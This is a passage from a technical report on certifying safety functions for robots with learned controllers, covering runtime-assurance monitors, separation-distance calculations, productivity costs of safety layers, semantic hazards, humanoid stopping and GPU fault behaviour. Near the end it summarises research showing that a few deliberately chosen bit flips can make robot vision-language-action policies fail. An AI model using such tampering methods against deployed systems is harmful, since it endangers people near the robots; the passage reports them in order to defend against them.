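**The monitor must act early enough.** TR 5469 requires the monitor to decide to switch while the robot can still reach a safe state. Suppose the safety layer waits for six camera frames to confirm that a person is present. At 20 frames per second, this takes 0.3 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 45 centimetres in that time. The safe separation from a stationary person then rises from 1.05 to 1.5 metres. The builder has to use the slowest permitted response in this calculation, not the average.

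**The back-up must work in every state in which the safety layer may switch to it.** If a wet floor or worn brakes reduce the robot's deceleration from 1.5 to 1.0 metre per second squared, its stopping distance from full speed rises to about 1.43 metres. The safety layer would still calculate 1.05 metres and so brake too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses physical failures that change how a machine responds. It adds a monitor for this uncertainty, which can also trigger the switch to the back-up, and a back-up controller that tolerates a class of these failures. For the warehouse robot, regular brake tests and a low assumed deceleration may be enough. The arm needs its own back-up for when it is holding a raised bin.

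Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the back-up controller. A robot could, for example, test before each move whether a complete braking manoeuvre would stay clear of people. Even a neural network can then serve as the back-up, but the checking program and its model of the machine still have to be correct.

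Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several verified back-up controllers in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. During operation, the robot calculates which states each back-up can handle in the current context. In their tests, the design kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

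Designers also have to decide what happens after the back-up takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in traditional Simplex the back-up stays in control permanently. The paper's own version can retrain the neural network after it proposes a potentially unsafe action, and can return control to it. A warehouse robot could resume when the zone is clear, if the risk assessment permits an automatic restart.

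The policy's quality matters even with a good safety layer. Hobbs and colleagues do not see run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A policy that repeatedly drives the robot towards people raises the demand rate on the stop function, just as a poor route planner does.

### When the safety layer has to recognise people

The argument for the warehouse robot is relatively simple because its scanner only measures distance and does not have to recognise anything. The robot can stop for a pallet just as it stops for a person. The argument for its arm is harder, because the arm must touch bins but must not touch hands. A distance limit that protects hands would also keep the gripper away from the bins. To treat hands and bins differently, the safety layer must be able to tell them apart. A builder who uses a neural network for this puts a learned component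 back inside the safety function, with the difficulties of specifying and testing it.

The experiment by Parma and colleagues illustrates the limit of a mathematical guarantee. They located the person with a camera system that tracks 18 points on the body and checked the position with a combined radar and camera sensor. The barrier function can keep the arm away from the position it receives, but neither it nor any later calculation can protect a hand that the tracking system misses.

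Builders can monitor a learned detector for signs of trouble. An input monitor compares each image with the training data and raises an alarm if it looks unfamiliar. Simple limits on brightness or contrast probably won't catch every unfamiliar image, because an image of a worker behind shrink-wrap may have ordinary pixel values. Other monitors examine activity inside the network, or estimate its uncertainty by comparing the outputs of several networks. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. It also allows monitors that use AI, but the builder then has to justify how independent the monitor is from the network it checks.

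Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested FAME, a system that checks a detector's output against a written rule. Engineers state the rule in a formal language, and a program turns it into monitoring code. In the test, the rule required a pedestrian detector to give any pedestrian within 30 metres a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran the detector in a driving simulator, in 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people.

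The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared from the detections. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. It used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the detector needed, which is too little to be an obstacle to using it.

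The sample is small, so with 29 of 31 cases detected, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. The scenarios also came from a simulator. In both missed cases, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that error. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the detector must not call a real pedestrian a statue. A simulator can check this because it contains the true identity of every object, but a robot in a warehouse has no such record. The monitor also has little data to check if the detector never finds a person, such as a worker already crouching behind a pallet when the robot arrives.

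Yang and Wang describe FAME as a practical route to certification under automotive standards, but they did not have it certified. On the warehouse robot, such a monitor could support a learned detector by flagging when people disappear from view, though it could not replace a sensor that detects them independently.

### Two designs that researchers have built

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed a safety architecture for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025, according to its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026). A simulated robot arm had learned by trial and error to carry a workpiece to a target while a person entered its workspace. The researchers listed the ways the learned controller could go wrong and chose a countermeasure for each significant risk. The resulting "AI Safety Envelope" surrounds the controller with measures for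 self-protection, self-monitoring and self-checking. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes the envelope as an implementation of the architectural measures in TR 5469.

The team tested the envelope in 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and using all of them together increased it more than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the controller would have been safe without it, but the institute considers the lost productivity acceptable.

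These results are evidence that the envelope makes the arm safer, but not that the arm is safe enough for a particular performance level. By the 3/n rule, even 10,000 scenarios without an accident would show only that fewer than about one in 3,300 ends in an accident, and only for the kinds of scenario in the simulator. *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as "paving the way" for use in safety-critical systems, but neither the paper nor the institute reports a certification.

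Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, took the more difficult approach of putting a learned detector inside the stop function. Aiming for category 3 and PL d, they built a prototype from two identical low-cost computers, each with its own power, memory and watchdog (a timer that triggers a safe state if the software hangs). The computers process the camera images independently, exchange regular signals to show that they are running, and monitor each other's voltages.

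Over 10,000 cycles in three scenarios, the system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average to turn an image into a safety signal, and never more than 58. The researchers then injected faults:

| Fault | Time to detect |
|---|---|
| AI processor hangs | 2 ms |
| supply voltage drops | 38 ms |
| regular signal from the other computer stops | 52 ms |
| sensor fails | 2,010 ms |

The last figure is high because the researchers chose a two-second threshold to avoid false alarms. At full speed, the warehouse robot would travel three metres in that time. The second computer is meant to provide protection during those two seconds, but it can't if dust or glare has disabled both cameras. A computer also takes about 40 seconds to restart after a serious fault, and a second fault during the restart could disable the stop function. A cautious builder would keep the robot stationary until both computers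 were running again.

If both computers run the same detector, they will probably miss the same people. Huang and colleagues evaluated the stop function mainly by its response time and fault detection, not by how often it missed people. The longest response time they measured is not a proven upper limit.

Huang and colleagues used a language model during development to turn the requirements of ISO 13849 into a formula for the safe distance. The formula multiplies the maximum relative speed by the response time and adds a margin, for example 1.5 times the braking distance. For the warehouse robot at 1.5 metres per second and a person approaching at 1.6, this gives about 1.3 metres. But the formula leaves out the distance the person walks during the second in which the robot brakes, so the robot needs about 2.5 metres. Huang and colleagues say that engineers must verify the language model's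 output, and this example shows why. They describe their work as a practical path towards full certification and do not claim to have achieved it.

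## Can a conservative safety layer leave the robot useful?

TR 5469, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it, calls for limits that restrict a learned component's safe behaviour as little as possible, and warns that simple limits can produce "behaviour that mimics the limiter itself". If the warehouse robot must stop whenever anyone is in the aisle, it will stand still for much of a busy shift, and an expensive learned policy will achieve little more than a cheap program. If the builder loosens the limits, the safety layer needs better information about where people are and what they are doing, which may have to come from a learned component.

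### How much distance does a walking person require?

The usual formula for separating people from moving robots comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moves it into a normative annex, which a builder must follow to claim conformity, and ties it more explicitly to functional safety. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use it in this form:

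S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + C

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, which the standards set at 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the robot's speed. The safety layer takes t_r to react, and the robot then takes t_s to stop and travels b while braking. C allows for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.0 metre per second and brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres, with allowances of 0.3 metres. A safety layer with a laser scanner might react in 0.2 seconds. One that waits for six camera frames to confirm it has found a person takes 0.3 seconds longer.

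| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.2 s | Reaction in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 0.96 m | 1.44 m |
| Robot drives on before braking | 0.20 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot brakes | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.66 m | 2.44 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of each total. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, so a sophisticated but slow detector can add more distance than it saves. The brakes in this example are stronger than the robot's earlier ones; at the earlier deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the first total would be 2.22 metres.

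### What happens in a two-metre aisle?

Meeting someone head-on costs the robot little. It detects the person from far off, brakes when the gap shrinks to 1.66 metres, and waits. Passing someone while moving is harder. Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres wide and the person takes up 0.4 metres. If they keep to opposite sides of the aisle, there is 1.0 metre between them. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and the same brakes, the formula becomes

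S = 0.62 + 0.84v + 0.2v²

where v is the robot's speed, so a gap of 1.0 metre permits about 0.41 metres per second. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the formula requires 1.1 metres even at a crawl, and the robot has to stand still until the person has gone.

The shelves are also a problem because the scanner cannot distinguish them from people. When the robot drives down the middle of the aisle, there are shelves 0.7 metres away on both sides, so a circular zone with a radius of 1.66 metres would keep it stopped permanently. The builder therefore has to trim the zone to fit between the shelves, which leaves too little distance to protect someone who steps out of a gap. At 0.7 metres, the formula permits only 0.09 metres per second. The builder can close off most of the gaps and make the robot creep past the rest.

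The working time a robot loses depends mainly on how long people stay near it. If it encounters ten people an hour and waits six seconds for each to walk past, it loses one minute per hour. If each person instead stands in the aisle for two minutes to pick goods, it loses 20 minutes, a third of its time.

### What safety layers cost in practice

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) compared safety layers for a robot arm. The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks at the robot's table, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws, for three minutes each while the robot stood still. They then simulated the robot's pick-and-place movements alongside each of the 30 recordings and calculated how much of its path it would have completed, compared with a robot that had no safety layer.

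| Safety layer | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Limit the energy of any possible contact | 92.6% |

The last layer, SARA shield, lets the arm touch people. It calculates where the person and each part of the arm could be in the next moments, and slows the arm so that a collision would stay below limits for pain and injury. The limits are stricter where the arm could trap someone against a table. On a real arm, SARA shield reached 93.7%, and last-moment stopping reached 55.9%.

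The fixed zone did so badly partly because the tasks kept people within the arm's reach, which is close to its worst case. The better results also depended on better sensing. SARA shield needs the position of each body part, with a known maximum error, whereas a permanent speed limit needs no information about people. Thumm and colleagues got these positions from a laboratory motion-tracking system. A builder who used a neural network instead would have to show that its errors stayed within the same bounds.

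Parma and colleagues, who built the ISO 10218 separation rules into a robot arm's controller, report an even larger difference. They simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work next to recorded human movements. A standard separation monitor, which assumes a person keeps approaching at constant speed, allowed only 41 laps of the task, about one every six minutes. A controller that also used the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot would get during a stop completed 789 laps and reached 93% of its target points. A version with more freedom to leave its path made 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points, so many of those laps were incomplete.

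The size of the gain is uncertain. The 789-lap controller averaged 81% of its planned speed and the standard monitor 15%, a ratio of about five, yet their lap counts differ by a factor of 19. In tests with a real arm and a live camera, the person was also sometimes closer than the permitted minimum while the arm was still moving towards them, because they had moved too quickly for it to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety allowance, which would reduce productivity somewhat.

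Studies in working factories found smaller productivity losses. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran a two-armed robot without fences on an electric-motor production line in South Korea. It soldered cables to 108 motors in just over five hours, while workers came to load parts and remove finished motors. A neural network monitored the surroundings with a lidar and slowed or stopped the arms. The researchers recorded the production of ten motors and replayed the data with different safety layers. Compared with no intervention, production took 9% longer with their own two-zone design, 11% longer with zones that grew and shrank with the arms' speed, and 23% longer with an immediate stop whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table.

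Workers needed to approach that robot only every 12 to 15 minutes, which helps explain the modest figures. The network is also an uncertified prototype. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.2 metres in an eighth of a second, so margins this small can work only if the arms stop almost immediately or stay well inside the edge of the table.

Bajrami and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, improved two working robot cells without changing how their safety layers operate. A larger protective field lets the robot move faster, but more passers-by enter the field and stop the robot. A smaller field causes fewer stops but requires the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is set up. A camera recorded people's movements over several shifts, and a program counted how often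 each possible field would have stopped the robot. In one cell, the required distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

The camera was not part of the safety function. A safety engineer reviewed the program's proposal before anyone changed the field, so a detection error could make the proposal worse but could not disable the scanner. Even so, the researchers found no further companies willing to take part. Firms worried about data protection and were reluctant to repeat a risk assessment for a cell that had already passed. The paper cites a survey of German system integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation.

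Graduated zones do not always help much. In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025) had one person make a scripted 30-second visit to a robot arm. Stopping the arm at every detection left it with 61.8% of its normal output. Slowing it when the person was in the outer zones and stopping it only when they were in the central one raised this to 66.7%, or 64.5% with smoother changes of speed. The camera-based system prevented 98% of collisions, which falls far short of PL d.

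### Hazards that distance, speed and force do not reveal

A robot can respect every limit on distance, speed and force and still do something dangerous. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls this a semantic safety problem, because the danger depends on what objects are and what people use them for. Its examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. The harm may also come long after the action, when stopping the robot no longer helps.

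Suppose the warehouse robot's arm picks up an open box cutter. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that a sharp object reduces the contact area and therefore the force that is safe in a collision. Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 0.49 joules when a blunt part of the robot traps a hand, but only 0.02 joules for an edge. If the arm acts on the hand like a 4.3-kilogram mass, as theirs did in one test, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.48 and 0.10 metres per second. A safety layer that has no information about what the gripper is holding could therefore permit almost five times the safe speed.

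If the builder assumes that the gripper always holds something sharp, the system doesn't need to recognise the object. In simulations of SARA shield, this assumption barely reduced the share of the path completed, which was 92.5% with sharp grippers and 92.6% with blunt ones, because the arm could seldom trap anyone. But the sharp shapes were edges, wedges and sheets rather than knife blades, and the safest rule for a box cutter is probably to keep it away from the robot.

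An unstable load presents a different difficulty, since the protective stop itself may cause the accident. A rigid stack starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds

g × half its width ÷ height of its centre of mass

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a stack of bins 0.4 metres wide with its centre of mass one metre up, that is about 2.0 metres per second squared. The robot in the separation example brakes at 2.5, so it could stop well short of a worker and still drop the stack on them. Braking at 1.5 would keep the stack upright but would require the longer separation of 2.22 metres. An open container of hot liquid may likewise spill in a sudden stop.

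A robot can take a wrong action while moving gently. For example, it might slowly set a heavy bin down in front of an emergency exit when nobody is nearby. Its scanner would measure a safe distance throughout, but the bin would become dangerous only when people needed to leave.

### Could anyone certify a check on meaning?

Researchers have begun to build safety layers that take account of what the robot is holding. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) expresses common-sense rules as barrier functions, which are also used to keep an arm at a distance from people. In a scene with 17 objects, its filter let the arm swing a dry sponge over electronic devices but restricted it much more when it held a cup of water. In a kitchen, the filter prevented the robot from placing a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields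 for Manipulation* (2026) assigns a risk to each pairing of a carried object with a nearby one, based on their relative positions. Carrying water above a laptop, for example, is risky even if nothing collides. Sinha and colleagues describe guardrails in which a language model examines the robot's candidate actions and intervenes.

An assessor would have to accept that such a check recognises the objects, has the right rules, and enforces them. Enforcement is the easiest to certify, because conventional code can keep a cup outside a forbidden region as reliably as it keeps an arm away from a person. Recognition is as hard to certify as a learned person detector. The rules are even harder to certify. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint, and without a list nobody can test whether the check is complete.

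Suppose the policy tries to hand someone a tool blade first once every 100 hours, and a learned check catches 95% of these attempts. The robot would still do it 5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, 500 times the PL d limit. To meet the limit, the check could miss at most one attempt in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, a builder would need about 30,000 varied test cases without a miss to support that figure. A team could perhaps stage this for one tool in one warehouse, but not for every object and action in a home. Sinha and colleagues argue that the guardrail for a general-purpose robot may need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's own abilities, in which case the guardrail would be about as hard to certify as the policy.

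A site can make some of these checks much simpler. If every bin with hazardous contents carries a machine-readable tag, ordinary code can read the tag and keep the bin low and upright. The safety argument then depends on correct tagging, which people can audit. Ordinary code can also detect some unstable loads using a load cell and a tilt sensor. For a closed list of known objects, certification looks achievable with existing methods.

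An open-ended check that prevents, say, 95% of dangerous handovers can still be worth installing without certification, as long as the builder claims no credit for it in the safety argument and nobody relaxes the certified limits because of it. However, its false alarms would slow work down, and operators may be tempted to switch it off.

### Robots that cannot safely stop

Even a perfect detector is of limited use if the robot has no safe way to respond. An arm that has pinned someone's hand against a shelf may keep pressing after it stops, so it needs to release or back away. Walking robots have this problem at every stop, because they fall over without power. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens used a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out where certification fails. They called the obstacle the "fail-passive gap", because machinery standards assume that cutting the power makes a machine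 safe.

The G1 carried small cubes between two stations in a partly enclosed area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency stop button were connected to a certified safety controller, which sent a stop command over a wireless link using PROFIsafe. This protocol adds numbering, checksums and time limits to messages so that the receiver can detect lost or corrupted ones. A program on the robot then commanded the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill.

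The researchers compared this chain with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine:

| Part of the safety function | Reference design | PFH of the reference | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | emergency stop button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | can be rated with existing methods |
| Evaluation | safety controller | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | can be rated with existing methods |
| Reaction | two contactors that cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | no rating possible yet |
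| Total | | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | none |

These figures are for the reference components. Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated the first two for their own equipment, and they cannot calculate the third because nobody has established how often the G1's proprietary balancing software fails, how many of its faults the robot detects, or which faults could disable several parts at once. The robot's computer is also not safety-rated hardware, so even the program that receives the stop command has no safety rating.

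Stopping is also unusually hard to specify for a legged robot. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down before it can stand still, so its stopping time depends on where it is in its step. Braking harder is not always safer, because an abrupt halt can knock the robot off balance.

Ding and colleagues interrupted the wireless link in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five could plausibly produce the same result. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, and the researchers put the worst-case response of the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds. That total includes 39 milliseconds for the wireless link, although the link's time limit is 192 milliseconds. Using the limit instead raises the total to about 1.3 seconds,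 the same as the slowest of the twelve tests. A person walks 2.1 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, and the robot's own movement towards the curtain must still be added.

A learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely might trigger the stop earlier and make falls rarer, but it gives a probability rather than a rating an assessor could use. Until someone can rate the balancing software, the builder has to assume the robot may fall and must keep people out of the area where it could land.

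### Where a conservative layer is enough

The case for conservative layers is strong where the operator controls the site. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm with a learned defect detector, installed in a Turkish kitchen-appliance factory. The team limited the arm's speed, marked separate zones for people and robots, trained the operators and wired an emergency stop through a safety controller. The detector was only about 85% accurate, but an operator checked everything it flagged. Inspection time per appliance still fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. The study does not show how fast the arm would have been without the limits, but the arm was clearly useful to the factory with them.

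A warehouse operator can do much the same with one-way aisles, separate times for human picking and robot traffic, and closed gaps in the shelving, all of which reduce how often a person and the robot need the same space. These measures require money and floor space, so part of the productivity loss shifts from the robot to the building. But they rely on equipment and methods that assessors already know, and a learned policy can still be useful for grasping varied goods and choosing routes.

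Homes, hospital corridors and crowded shops offer far fewer such options. Under the formula used for the aisle, a robot 0.6 metres from someone in a narrow kitchen is not allowed to move, even slowly. A robot that helps a person out of bed has to touch them. Sinha and colleagues recommend making such robots light, soft and weak, but a robot with a soft gripper can still hand a child the wrong food. In these places, the robot needs perception that can tell people, body parts and objects apart, and people's safety will depend on that perception being right. Sinha and colleagues argue this from examples rather than accident data, so it is unclear how common the semantic hazards would be, but the conclusion about close contact follows from the distances alone.

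Measurements of how much a safety layer reduces a robot's performance come almost entirely from arms at fixed stations, in laboratories and a handful of factory cells. None of these studies tested a wheeled robot with an arm in a shared warehouse aisle, and none took place in a home. Bajrami and colleagues see mobile robots with arms as a promising next step for their method, because such robots already switch protective fields as they move between stations. A learned camera system could record where people walk at each station, and an engineer could then approve a suitable field for that station. A conventional scanner would still trigger the stop.

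## Can GPUs, Linux and ROS 2 carry safety software?

Most learned robot software runs on a platform that nobody designed for safety functions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does the network's arithmetic, thousands of operations at a time. The Linux operating system divides the processor and memory among programs. ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is a collection of open-source libraries that those programs use to exchange messages. All three can stay outside the safety function if a certified scanner and a safety controller stop the warehouse robot. But if the camera network triggers the stop, the builder has to justify all three as well as the network, because they are then part of the safety function.

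### What any platform has to show

A safety platform needs an upper bound on its response time. Suppose the computer usually processes a camera image in 40 milliseconds but occasionally takes 400. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot usually travels 6 centimetres in that time but occasionally 60, so the protective zone has to allow for 60. Huang and colleagues, who built a stop function on two low-cost computers, warn that software delays on such chips can exceed a strict safety time limit.

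The platform must also keep other software from interfering with the safety software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers, treats all software on a computer as safety software unless the developers demonstrate adequate independence. This independence must cover memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, and the operating system's own data structures. Without it, a logging program could fill the memory and stop the detector from running, so the builder would have to develop the logging program to SIL 2 as well. An annex to part 3 of IEC (2010) describes techniques for separating programs that share a computer.

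The platform also has to detect its own faults. The usual measures include memory tests, checksums over the stored program, and watchdog timers, which the program must reset regularly. A windowed watchdog also reacts if the reset comes too early, for example because the program has skipped a step. But as *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out, a watchdog can miss a program that runs on time but calculates the wrong answer.

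Finally, an assessor needs to know who specified, reviewed and tested the platform's software, and which faults remain. This is usually the hardest requirement to meet for software that someone else wrote for another purpose.

### Three routes for existing software

IEC 61508-3 offers three routes for reusing software in a safety function. Route 1, compliant development, applies when the supplier followed the standard from the start. Even then, the 61508 Association expects the assessor to check that the certificate covers the version, hardware and build tools the builder will use.

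Under Route 2, called "proven in use", the supplier needs auditable records of how many copies run in the field, how long they run and which faults users report. Untraceable bulk licence sales don't count, because some copies may never have run. The supplier then has to compare the records with the failure limit for the SIL and estimate the confidence that the software meets it. For SIL 2, three million failure-free hours would give 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the stop function.

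A technical specification from 2016, IEC TS 61508-3-1, makes this route much narrower. It allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and 2. It also requires documentation of every combination of input data, execution sequence and timing that will occur in the new use. These combinations must have occurred in the earlier use with the same relative frequency, on identical hardware. If a library has run for ten million hours on robots with last year's processor, those hours do not support a claim for this year's. Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* adds that even after a successful claim, the builder must still calculate the rate of random hardware failures in the usual way.

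Route 3 is an assessment of existing software whose developers did not follow the standard. The builder writes the missing requirements and design specification, reviews and tests all parts of the code, and identifies every credible way the code could fail. The builder must also remove any functions the robot doesn't need or show that they can do no harm.

A builder can combine routes. For instance, field records might justify an old release, a later assessment might cover the changes up to the present, and compliant development might cover everything after that. Every route requires a safety manual listing the software's known defects, permitted configurations and rules for use. If no evidence supports the manual, the 61508 Association rules the software out for safety functions.

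### Why GPUs are hard to predict

A GPU runs tasks from a queue, so the detector may have to wait for another task to finish. Suppose the detector needs 20 milliseconds per image, and the learned policy has just started a 30-millisecond task. If the GPU finishes that task first, the detector's result arrives after 50 milliseconds. Many GPUs can interrupt a running task, but manufacturers publish little about the rules that govern this, so an outside engineer may be unable to calculate the longest wait.

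Memory causes delays too, because the GPU and the main processor in a robot's computer usually share it. If the detector reads two gigabytes per image over a connection that carries 200 gigabytes per second, reading alone takes 10 milliseconds. If other programs use three quarters of the connection's capacity, it takes 40 milliseconds. Reserving processor cores for the detector would not prevent this slowdown.

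GPU results can also vary from run to run. Computers round each floating-point result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits long sums among many parallel units and may combine the partial sums in whatever order they finish. The differences are normally tiny, but they can move a detector's score from 0.5000001 to 0.4999999, across the threshold for stopping the robot.

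This variation also complicates redundancy. If a safety controller compares two channels and requires identical outputs, harmless rounding differences will stop the robot. If it allows small differences, it will also miss faults that change the output by equally small amounts. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the order of the additions, which usually slows the network, or by converting the network to integers, whose sums are the same in any order.

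The order may also change when developers rebuild the software. Many compilers for neural networks try several ways of doing each calculation and keep the fastest, so two builds of the same network can differ. Under IEC 61508, such a compiler is a tool whose output ends up in the safety software, and the builder has to assess how the compiler's errors could affect that software. The 61508 Association recommends disabling a compiler's optimisations or using them at the lowest feasible level. That is hard with a GPU, which needs heavily optimised code to be fast enough.

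Much of the GPU's software is also proprietary. A builder can test whether a closed library multiplies matrices correctly, but cannot review its code for a later assessment under route 3, and so in practice depends on the GPU's manufacturer for safety evidence. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the precompiled core of an existing fault-injection tool did not support the researchers' newer GPU driver, so they had to build their own tool.

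### What one wrong bit can do

Cosmic rays and other radiation can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip, which engineers call a soft error. The harm depends largely on the bit's position. If a network parameter has the value 0.5 in the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit of its fraction changes it to about 0.50000006, while flipping the top bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *V-ABFT* (2026) ranks exponent errors as potentially catastrophic and most fraction errors as minor noise.

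A wrong value in a network spreads because each layer feeds the next. A corrupted parameter affects every image until someone reloads it. A corrupted intermediate result affects only one image, but it can enter many of the next layer's sums and so change most of the output.

TR 5469, as the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it, says that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors, citing two studies. It suggests that developers check this by changing individual parameters to imitate hardware faults. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on three object detectors in *Hardware faults that matter*. They injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into the parameters and another 50,000 into the intermediate results, then compared the detections with those of the fault-free network. A bit flip in a parameter silently changed the detections in 1.5% to 4.2% of images,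 and one in an intermediate result did so in 0.4% to 1.8%.

Most flips were therefore harmless, which supports the statement in TR 5469, but the harmful ones could be severe. In the YOLOv3 detector, they typically created dozens or hundreds of objects that did not exist. In the Faster R-CNN detector, they created none but erased an average of 10% to 33% of the correct detections. For the warehouse robot, a false object causes an unnecessary stop, whereas failing to detect a person may lead to a collision. Yet Faster R-CNN's standard accuracy score hardly changed, because the damage was concentrated in a few images.

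Errors that persist across frames are more dangerous than errors in a single frame. Qutub and colleagues also forced bits permanently to 1 while YOLOv3 processed a video, and counted an error as persistent if it lasted for at least 10 of 15 frames, or about a third of a second. About 2% to 3% of the faults made YOLOv3 persistently detect imaginary objects, and far fewer made it persistently miss real ones. They did not repeat the video test with Faster R-CNN, whose errors in single images were the dangerous kind.

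Whether a few per cent is low enough depends on how often bits flip. Suppose an uncorrected flip alters the detector's parameters once in 10,000 hours, and 1.5% of these flips make it lose people. The result is

10⁻⁴ × 0.015 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which exceeds the entire PL d limit. If error-correcting memory repairs 99% of the flips, the rate drops to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the detector's own mistakes matter far more. A builder therefore needs both numbers, and TR 5469 gives neither.

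Random tests may also miss the few bits that matter most. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a guided search that found almost 30 times as many hazardous faults in the networks of a production driver-assistance system as the best existing method. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies stored as 8-bit integers. Hundreds of random flips did no harm, but one to five chosen flips made some policies fail completely. On a real robot, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded without flips, 16 of 20 with an emulation of 100 random flips, and none with 100 chosen flips.

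These findings are compatible. Cosmic rays flip bits at random, so the average effect of a flip is the right basis for a PFH. An attacker can choose which bits to flip, so low average vulnerability does not protect against tampering, and the builder has to protect the parameters separately.

A fault in the GPU's logic is different from a flipped bit in memory. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in individual logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. They ran 63 small test programs and recorded about 25,000 cases of the GPU giving wrong results without warning. Just over half of the wrong values were zeros, and about 48% were other valid-looking numbers. Only 1% were infinities or "not a number" codes, the values that simple software checks detect.

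Among the valid-looking wrong numbers, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in a single bit. Flipping one parameter bit at a time, as TR 5469 suggests, therefore doesn't imitate this kind of fault. The faults also often corrupted results in regular patterns. A single fault in the control logic could spoil 20% to 75% of the output from the affected part of the GPU. The study doesn't show how often GPUs develop such faults, because the researchers put one into every run. It also needed the GPU's internal design, which robot builders don't have.

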